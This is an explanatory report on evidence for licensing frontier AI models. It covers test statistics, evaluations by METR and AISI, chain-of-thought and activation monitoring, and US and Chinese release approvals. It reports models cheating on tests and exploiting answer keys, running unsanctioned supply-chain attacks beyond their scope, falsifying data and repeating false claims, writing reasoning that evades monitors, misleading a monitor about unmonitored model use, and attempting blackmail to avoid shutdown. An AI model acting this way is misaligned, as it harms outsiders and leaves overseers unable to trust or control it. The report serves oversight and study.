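An authority could test the models again. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, only 4 of the 100 dangerous models would pass both tests, along with 729 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a model that passed was dangerous would fall from 2.4 per cent after one test to about 0.5 per cent after two.

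But errors are rarely independent. Suppose that 15 of the 20 dangerous models that passed did so because evaluators lacked a tool the models needed, and the other five passed by chance. A second test by the same team with the same tools would catch nearly all of the five and none of the 15. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing both tests would be 2.1 per cent, barely lower than after passing one.

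Repeating the test more times could even make a pass less reassuring. If the false alarms are independent and a single flag is enough to fail a model, only about 314 of the 900 safe models would pass ten tests in a row. The 15 dangerous models would still pass, and would then make up 4.6 per cent of all the models that passed.

Successes can also share a cause, as the 23 Zero Energy runs did, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of how much testing a developer has done. An authority learns more from tests that would fail for different reasons, such as tests by another team, with other tools or on a different kind of task, or an examination of the training records.

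### One model, three time horizons

METR measures the length of tasks a model can handle by its 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. It doesn't measure how long the model can run. A long horizon would suggest that a model could carry out substantial research or engineering on its own.

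METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended mainly on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
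|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

None of these ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have, because it never had to. Leaving cheats out removes much of the evidence on long tasks, which is already scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Counting a cheat as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

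How to score a model that finds the answer key depends on what the authority is worried about. Finding the key doesn't count if the authority wants to know whether the model could run a long research project, but it is a small example of the relevant skill if the concern is break-ins.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores shared by OpenAI that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. An authority could reasonably reach the same conclusion, provided it recorded that it relied on the trend and those scores, not on the time horizon.

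If a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold on METR's usual method and above it on the other two. The interval for the usual method also includes 24 hours, so the developer and the authority could argue indefinitely about whether the model needed a licence. The test would better justify a licence condition requiring someone to check the model's work for shortcuts. In AISI's cyber evaluations, every model tested also attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

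### What GPT-6 Astra did when it had a choice

In the summer of 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's cyber tests, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations, based on that incident and similar ones, that AISI used to test GPT-6 Astra's propensities.

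In each simulation, the model received a difficult hacking exercise with a specified target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every computer and person, so the model could not cause real damage. The evaluators wanted to know whether it would attack outsiders through a supply-chain attack, inserting harmful code into public software that the target relied on. They generated 100 scenarios, ran each five times, and switched off the OpenAI classifiers that are meant to block hacking.

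GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These rates may be too low, because some runs ended before the model had finished.

Souly and colleagues then took the ten scenarios that had provoked the behaviour most often in early tests and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A licence condition that relied only on clear instructions would therefore still leave complete attacks in about 8 per cent of runs in these scenarios.

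In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. A licence that required human approval for risky actions would have to ensure that a human answered the requests.

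The main difficulty is that the model often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real and sometimes cited the simulation as a justification, so it might have behaved better on a real network. But it also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and at least one of its supposed proofs of simulation relied on miscounting a 64-character code as 63 characters. Souly and colleagues think simulation awareness may explain part of the increase between models but can't say how much.

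OpenAI's own alignment tests of the same two models suggested that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, according to its safety overview. This and AISI's finding could both be true, because a model may behave better on average but worse in one kind of situation. AISI examined only one type of misconduct, in scenarios designed to provoke it, so its figure of 29.2 per cent is a poor forecast of how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use. OpenAI's average is also a poor guide to what happens when a hacking task goes badly.

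An authority could use AISI's result to require a closed network and close monitoring whenever Astra does cyber work. The result does not show how many incidents to expect, or whether the released product would behave this way with its classifiers on.

A clean result would be even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that testing before release can't determine whether this has happened without deep access to the developer's systems. So if a developer reports a sharp improvement after a bad result, the authority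 should ask what changed in training before it relaxes any conditions.

### Testing the safeguards

Systems rarely pass safeguard tests outright. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the protections of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its experts needed to find a method that works for many dangerous requests had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

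Every system fails eventually, so an authority learns more from the time and skill needed to break the safeguards than from the fact that they broke. Several hours of expert work can be an obstacle if the developer notices the attempts and closes the account. It is a much smaller obstacle if somebody publishes the method, because everyone else can then use it in minutes. Before licensing a release, an authority would therefore want to know both how long the experts took to find a weakness and how quickly the developer detects and repairs new ones.

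Monitoring needs to be tested separately. OpenAI instructed Astra-class models to evade the software that checks their written reasoning, and concluded that the models could sometimes do so. The result does not show that they do this unprompted, but it weakens any safety case that relies on monitoring, as Aldermere's did.

An authority can learn little about published weights from tests of a hosted product. In October 2026 AISI assessed a safeguard for open biological models in which the developer removes dangerous material from the training data. The safeguard worked, but did not necessarily survive further training on new data, so an authority deciding whether to license publication of the weights would need to test more than the unmodified model.

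### People with and without the model

A model may score well on a written biology test and still be of little help to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, provides the best evidence on this. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices in two groups attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a procedure for producing viruses. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models.

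Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the group without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

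The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it was too small to rule out a smaller but still worrying one. The researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology gave a more alarming summary of AISI's work in the same year, saying that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. The two accounts may reflect different tasks, but the government release includes no trial data to compare.

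An authority could use the trial to reject the argument that a high score on a written test proves that beginners can now make a biological weapon. But the authority could not use the trial to clear a model from late 2026, because the models in the trial were more than a year older, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The trial also does not cover trained biologists, who might gain more from a model because they can already do the practical work.

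Uplift studies are probably too slow to decide individual applications. A trial that takes three months to run and longer to analyse would finish after the developer had replaced the model. The studies seem more useful for checking quicker tests. For example, if novices did no better with a model that had scored above a certain level on a written test, the authority would know that this score alone was too low a threshold for refusing a licence.

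### When developers respond to the test

The arithmetic so far assumes that candidates arrive at random, but developers choose whether to apply and usually know more about their models than the authority does. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out when a regulator can design a test that deters non-compliant developers and still attracts compliant ones.

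In their model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on the test evidence. The burden of proof is on the developer, as it is under any licence. For a simple licence that a developer either gets or doesn't, the test deters a non-compliant developer if

chance of passing × value of the licence ≤ fee.

Suppose a licence is worth $1 billion to Aldermere and the application fee is $10 million. The test in the earlier example passes 20 per cent of dangerous models, so applying with one would be worth $200 million on average, twenty times the fee. Developers with doubtful models would have a strong incentive to apply, and the share of dangerous candidates might rise well above 10 per cent. To remove that incentive, the authority would need to detect at least 99 per cent of dangerous models or increase the fee to $200 million. A compliant developer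 with a 90 per cent chance of passing would still profit from applying at the higher fee, but a start-up might not be able to raise the money. A large penalty for developers found to have applied with a dangerous model could have a similar effect without the high fee.

Even a very accurate test can't always separate compliant results from non-compliant ones. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable test exists if and only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. "Closed" means that a result on the boundary counts as non-compliant. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant results is also non-compliant.

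Checklists often break the second condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90 per cent of dangerous requests in each of two fields, biology and cyber security. One model refuses 99 per cent in biology and 85 per cent in cyber security, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer could meet both requirements without improving either model by sending each request to one of the two with equal probability, because the combined service would refuse 92 per cent in each field.

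The authority can close this gap by requiring the average of the two rates to exceed 95 per cent, which no mixture of failing models can reach. But it would then turn away a developer whose single model refuses 92 per cent of requests in each field. Singh and colleagues show that a regulator with such a checklist must either leave a gap for mixtures or reject some developers that should pass. In one of their experiments, a regulator that checked a provider against each of three forbidden patterns separately licensed a provider that mixed all three, but a regulator that also forbade mixtures did not.

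It is debatable whether the mixed service evades the rule. If the authority cares only about the average number of dangerous answers, the 92 per cent score is an adequate measure. If an attacker can repeat a request until the weaker model receives it, the mixture is more dangerous than the score suggests. The authority should decide which of these risks it wants to limit before it writes the requirement. It could also avoid the problem by licensing each model in the service separately, which requires access beyond the interface that customers use.

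The theorem assumes that behaviour is the same in tests as in real use. That was a fair assumption for the paper's experiments, which used a bird-recognition task and simulated data. It is much less safe for a frontier model that can detect when it is being tested. Such a model may comply in tests but not in use, and no fee or choice of threshold would correct for that.

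## What models can report about themselves

An authority that doubts a test result can question the model or look for evidence inside it. Models can supply evidence in three ways. They can answer questions about their own training and conduct, but the answers may be false. They produce written reasoning and internal numbers that others can examine, but these traces may be incomplete or ambiguous. They can also read logs and applications for the authority, but they may overlook things.

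### An inspector asks about biology

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether Aldermere's second model was trained on a specialised biology collection. She asks the model whether its training data included biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA and proteins, and it answers no.

The model has no list of the documents it trained on. Each document changed the weights slightly, mostly by making the model better at predicting similar text, so the inspector would learn more by testing that skill. She could type in part of a gene from a harmless bacterium and see whether the model continues it correctly. DNA has four letters, so the chance of guessing the next 30 at random is about 1 in 10¹⁸. A correct continuation would be strong evidence that the training data included this gene or a close relative of it. But scientific papers and web pages also contain sequences, so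 it would not show that Aldermere had added a special collection of DNA data. A wrong continuation would prove little, because models can't reproduce most of what they train on.

The model might also infer an answer from what it can do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a protein's function from its raw sequence. A model that can do this could reasonably conclude that its training data included such sequences. The inspector could draw the same conclusion by observing the ability, so the model's answer would add almost no evidence.

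Finally, the "no" may be a reply that Aldermere taught the model. Developers often train models on answers to questions about the models themselves, and this answer might be cautious wording from the company's lawyers or text left over from an earlier model. A developer that wanted to hide the data could also train the model to deny it.

| What the inspector wants to know | What the model can contribute | What would settle it |
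|---|---|---|
| Did training include this sequence? | A correct continuation suggests that it included this one or a similar one | A search of the training files |
| Did Aldermere add a specialised collection? | Skill with many rare sequences is a clue | Download and purchase records, and the list of data sources for the run |
| How much was there, and at what stage of training? | Almost nothing | Training logs |
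| Did Aldermere remove dangerous sequences? | Skill with them suggests that the filter failed | The filter's code and samples of what it removed |

If the model reports that it was not trained on certain sequences but continues several rare ones correctly, the inspector has a good reason to demand the files. She could not refuse a licence because of the contradiction alone, since the model's report may be mistaken.

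### How well models know themselves

Models can accurately report some things about their own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices that never described the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Other models in the study had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changed their behaviour. Some could report that they had one, but they could not normally identify the trigger. A model's answers might therefore show an inspector the general direction in which fine-tuning had pushed it, but not the details.

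*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained the stronger GPT-4o on records of Llama's behaviour to make the same predictions. Llama was right about 49 per cent of the time and GPT-4o about 32 per cent, so Llama seemed to be using information that wasn't in the records. But it was still wrong about half the time, and the method failed on more complex tasks.

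A more direct experiment changes a model's internal state and tests whether the model notices. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model, which then reported the concept at a rate of 0.54. When they disabled a small group of components that pass such patterns along, the rate fell to 0.09, but disabling the same number of random components did not reduce it. This is fairly good evidence that some self-reports depend on what is happening inside the model. However, the experiment tested reports about the model's state at that moment, and the inspector asked about training that ended months ago.

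### Training models to admit misconduct

OpenAI has tried to make models report their own behaviour more honestly. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after each answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it had followed them. A grader rewarded the report only for honesty, and an admission never reduced the reward for the answer. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

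That figure covers all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of them, it would have failed to admit 4.4/20, or 22 per cent, of its misconduct. OpenAI thought most of these failures occurred because the model was confused and didn't realise it had done anything wrong. If so, the failures would be less sinister, but an authority would find them no easier to detect.

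A confession in a licensing case could have much more serious consequences, since it might lead the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. A developer with a licence at stake has a reason to train the model not to make embarrassing admissions. Even a well-meaning developer can reward honesty only when the grader can tell what happened. The grader often can't do this when misconduct is carefully hidden, so training might teach a model to admit the faults that graders catch and deny the others.

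When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's system card. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Seventeen cases are too few to measure honesty well, and a model that misbehaved less often would give evaluators even fewer. Even if Astra had admitted all 17, its true rate of concealment could have been as high as 16 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

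Suppose a licensing authority thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has broken a rule. If the model has broken it, it admits this 75 per cent of the time, and if it hasn't, it falsely admits a breach 2 per cent of the time. An admission then raises the probability of a breach to 81 per cent, and a denial lowers it to 2.8 per cent. If the rate of true admissions falls to 20 per cent when a licence is at stake, an admission still raises the probability to 53 per cent, but a denial lowers it only to 8.3 per cent.

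An authority should therefore treat confessions as leads and give denials very little weight. It could require agents to write a confession after every task, which would take few resources, and compare a sample of the confessions with the logs. It should never close an investigation because of a model's denial.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before it answers, can show why it did something as well as what it did. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called reading the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning had become substantially less useful for monitoring.

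OpenAI gave Astra tasks and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer questions about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers planted a hint and asked the second model whether it had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both. It usually learned less from Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's own, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. In one set of health questions, though, hints changed Astra's answers, but even its longer reasoning justified those answers in a way that appeared unrelated to the hints.

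OpenAI also tested whether models could control their reasoning on request, for example by alternating capital and small letters. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer.

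Astra could therefore write innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else, at least when the task is easy enough to do without written steps. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so the written record should still help detect misconduct that takes a lot of planning. But Astra can now do more tasks without written steps, and OpenAI cites AISI evaluations suggesting that these tasks may be about ten times as long as before.

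An authority that finds a plan to break a rule in a model's reasoning has strong grounds to investigate, but it can infer much less from reasoning that looks clean, especially on a short task. It should require developers to keep records of the model's actions alongside its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage company systems secretly, a specialised monitor given both missed almost nothing, though its designers had accepted a high risk of false alarms. The company's everyday monitoring system sometimes failed to give the sabotage a high enough priority to page the security team.

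OpenAI concludes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. In its system card, the company says it won't let that reasoning become harder to monitor past an unstated limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary on the card, it is very likely that within a year this kind of monitoring will no longer be able to do the job now expected of it.

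A licence could set the limit and require the developer to repeat the test after every material change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). He and other experts worried that competitors would extend Astra's reported use of "looped Transformers". These run the same layers of the model several times, so they can do more computation between written words. OpenAI is fairly confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Regulators could apply a standard based on test results without settling whether it did, and the standard wouldn't ban a design that turned out to be harmless.

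### Reading a model's internal activations

A model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Anyone with the weights can record these numbers, but it is hard to tell what they mean. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a method called the Jacobian lens that translates some of them into words:

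J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

h is the list of activations at a middle layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer. J records how a small change in h affects h_final, at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. W is the model's table for converting final activations into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, whether or not it actually produces them.

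The researchers tried the lens on a model that others had trained to exploit known biases in the software that graded its answers, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the task was to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

The researchers also used it on a test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never did so in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" showed up in its activations. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. An authority could use an experiment like this to find out whether a model did well on a test partly because it recognised the test.

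Certifying a model because the lens found nothing would be much riskier. The lens mostly detects concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers say a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the part of the model the lens reads. In another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the warning words appeared only on programming prompts, so an inspector who used other prompts would have missed them.

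A positive reading also needs interpretation. The word "fake" appeared when one model detected that its search results were invented, and when another was about to make up a software bug and report it as a real finding. An authority that only counted suspicious words would treat both models alike.

Training can also change the internal readings. The same researchers trained a model on the ethical reflections it should give if interrupted and asked. Words such as "honest" then became more prominent inside it during ordinary work, and its behaviour improved. This is good for safety, but it means a developer can alter the activations by training what the model says about itself, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems. For now, an authority with access to the weights could use the lens to choose which models and tasks to examine more closely.

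### Using models to read the records

Developers already produce far more records than an authority could read. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Software checks their actions before they happen, and in that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and a human sees about 50 of these. An authority would need about 560 inspectors to read everything flagged at this one company, if each inspector spent ten minutes on a transcript and read for 30 hours a week.

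Models could do most of this reading and also check applications. Given Aldermere's results for each checkpoint, a model would probably find that all four escapes came from the newest one, which the pooled rate doesn't show. It could also check every number in a safety case of several hundred pages against the logs and list the assumptions that no test supports.

But a model that reviews another model's work can be persuaded by the other model's explanation. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and described this change as a permitted test alongside genuine work. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions accepted that explanation. A safety case is also written to persuade, and the developer's own model may increasingly help write it. An authority should have its reviewer form a view from the raw records before reading the developer's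 explanation.

### An index that rates its own maker

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which is meant to measure how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does, shows why it matters who does the rating. Anthropic's own models rated the work from Slack messages and other internal records. They used a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), developed by the research group Epoch AI. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The models put 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

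A licensing authority could use this figure, for example, to decide when a developer must give a fuller account of who checks its models' research. But Claude was, in effect, assessing its own importance. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Claude might overstate its role by counting decisions that a researcher made in conversation, or understate it by missing its own contribution where a person wrote the final message.

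Independent sampling could correct much of this. The authority would draw 400 work records at random and have people rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. If the sample matched the overall figure, Claude would have put 104 of them at AL4. Suppose the human raters agree about 78 of these and put 15 of the other 296 at AL4 as well. Their estimate would be 93 out of 400, or 23 per cent, plus or minus about 4 points. That would be consistent with Anthropic's overall figure, even though Claude was wrong about a quarter of the tasks it said it led. Those errors would matter if the authority wanted to know whether AI leads particular tasks, such as writing the software that monitors the next model.

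Sampling can't correct for work that nobody recorded, or for an odd way of dividing research into tasks. The authority would have to draw the sample from a complete list of projects and interview some of the staff. It might also have to question the measure itself. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument about the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the cited survey on the use of the model weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. A second model asked only to check the survey's arithmetic would probably have missed both problems.

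METR's embedded staff at Anthropic may already have enough access to sample the company's work records in this way.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

Serious incidents may occur only once in many thousands of transcripts, so a random sample of 400 would probably miss them. An authority would need models to search all the logs, and might use two so that each could catch what the other missed. If the two made independent errors, it could also estimate how many incidents both had missed. Suppose one model finds 40 incidents and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second model found 24 of the first model's 40, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all incidents, the total is 30/0.6 = 50. Together the models found 46, so both missed about four.

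If there were another 20 incidents of a kind that neither model recognises, the true total would be 70, but the calculation would still give 50. The authority would believe it had nearly finished when 24 incidents remained. Both models are more likely to miss the same incidents if they come from the developer under review, because they may have learned from similar data and graders. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies.

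Using a competitor's model would therefore help, but perhaps less than an authority might hope. The developer might also object to a competitor's model reading its trade secrets, in which case the authority could run the model on a sealed computer at the developer's site.

The authority can also plant examples in the logs to find out whether both models miss the same kinds of incident, provided that neither model wrote the examples. Its staff could write 100 realistic incidents, based on what investigators found after the Hugging Face attack and on methods that nobody has yet seen an agent use. If each model misses 20, and they are nearly all the same 20, a third model of the same kind would probably miss them too. The authority should then assign its human inspectors to those types of incident.

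## Release approvals in practice and approval powers in draft law

Between June and September 2026, the US government influenced when and to whom companies released several of the most capable AI models, although no statute required the companies to ask permission. This is the closest the United States has come to having a licensing authority for frontier AI. The public record contains little about what officials knew, who decided or what standard they applied, and least about the standard.

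### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it, after consulting other officials.

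The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners receive it. Officials may therefore see the model well before the public does.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so officials would learn little from it about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or tends to exceed its instructions. The order also doesn't specify what should happen after a worrying result. Its threshold determines which models officials examine, but it sets no second threshold above which a developer should hold a model back.

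Under section 3(c), nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. A further clause prevents companies from enforcing the order in court.

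The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the reviews were too short. It also said participating companies might face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. The government could therefore learn something about training from a release review, but only what the company agreed to share.

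### From Mythos to Astra

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and at that stage it chose the participating organisations itself.

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. This forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). American export law can require a licence to send a controlled item abroad or to release controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States. A company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a chatbot, which may explain why Americans lost access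 too.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release after the company previewed its plans and the models' capabilities. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

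*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval. CNBC relied on two unnamed people for this report. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

The administration finalised its framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models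 it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

| Event in 2026 | What the government is known to have received | Who decided | Published standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to Mythos, April | Not public | Anthropic | Anthropic's own |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable, 12 June | Not public | Commerce Department | None for the decision |
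| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI's plans, a preview of capabilities and information about partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | None |
| Broad release of GPT-5.6, reported 8 July | Not public | The administration, according to Axios | None |
| Choice of partners, reported in July | Proposed lists of partners | The administration, according to CNBC's sources | None |
| Review of GPT-6 Astra, by September | The model, according to Altman | Not public | None; the framework is confidential |

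It is unclear what OpenAI meant by previewing GPT-5.6's capabilities. Officials may have tested the model themselves, watched a demonstration or read the company's results, and these would justify very different degrees of confidence. Twelve days passed between the limited preview and the reported approval.

Axios reported the approval three days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Officials reviewing GPT-5.6 had no particular reason to ask about the unreleased research model that led the attack.

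Without the results of the Astra review, outsiders can't tell whether American officials missed the hacking ability that the UK's Zero Energy test later revealed or knew about it before the September release. They therefore can't judge how good the US government's tests are.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare article and the one for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". He accepts that no single step created it, but argues that OpenAI could hardly treat a request to limit its own launch as optional after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two products. Although he thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, he objects that the president took control of releases in secret and without explicit authority from Congress.

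The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar complaint. It points out that the government can restrict a model without meeting published criteria or giving reasons, and argues that companies cannot appeal. It cites Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, who has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". This is probably the best evidence for Conner's view, because an official tied the penalty to a company's cooperation rather than to how dangerous its model was.

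Cato somewhat overstates the lack of legal remedies. In 2018, Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary administrative review, but companies can still bring constitutional claims. Anthropic is also challenging the Defense Department in federal court over its separate decision to call the company a "supply chain risk". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticizes the government more narrowly, for using powers that were not designed for frontier AI and for giving the affected company no due process.

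The White House responds that participation is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. OpenAI also described what it received as a request.

A licence, as defined earlier, is a legally required permission that an authority grants on evidence and can revoke. Anthropic faced a legal restriction after 12 June, but it had been free to offer its models until the government acted. The restriction looks more like an emergency stop order than a licence. No known law would have barred OpenAI from a full launch on 26 June. It delayed at the government's request, and nobody outside the company and the government knows what evidence persuaded officials to agree to the broad release.

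The White House is therefore right about the legal form, but Conner is probably right about the pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement amounts to a voluntary review backed by a threat. This may be worse for a developer than a licence, because approval gives no legal protection. The Commerce Department could still have imposed controls on GPT-5.6 the next day. For the public, the arrangement has the same weakness as a stop order, because the model is released if officials are unsure or busy.

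The dispute would be easier to settle if a company released a covered model without a review. If the government did nothing, the White House's description would look much more convincing. No such case is publicly known, though secrecy around participation could hide one.

### How China approves public services

China has a much more formal approval requirement. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice this covers most general-purpose chatbots.

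The provider submits its assessment, details of its training data and how workers labelled it, lists of blocked keywords, and its test questions. Technical requirements from February 2024, which a similar national standard has since replaced, set pass marks for the assessment:

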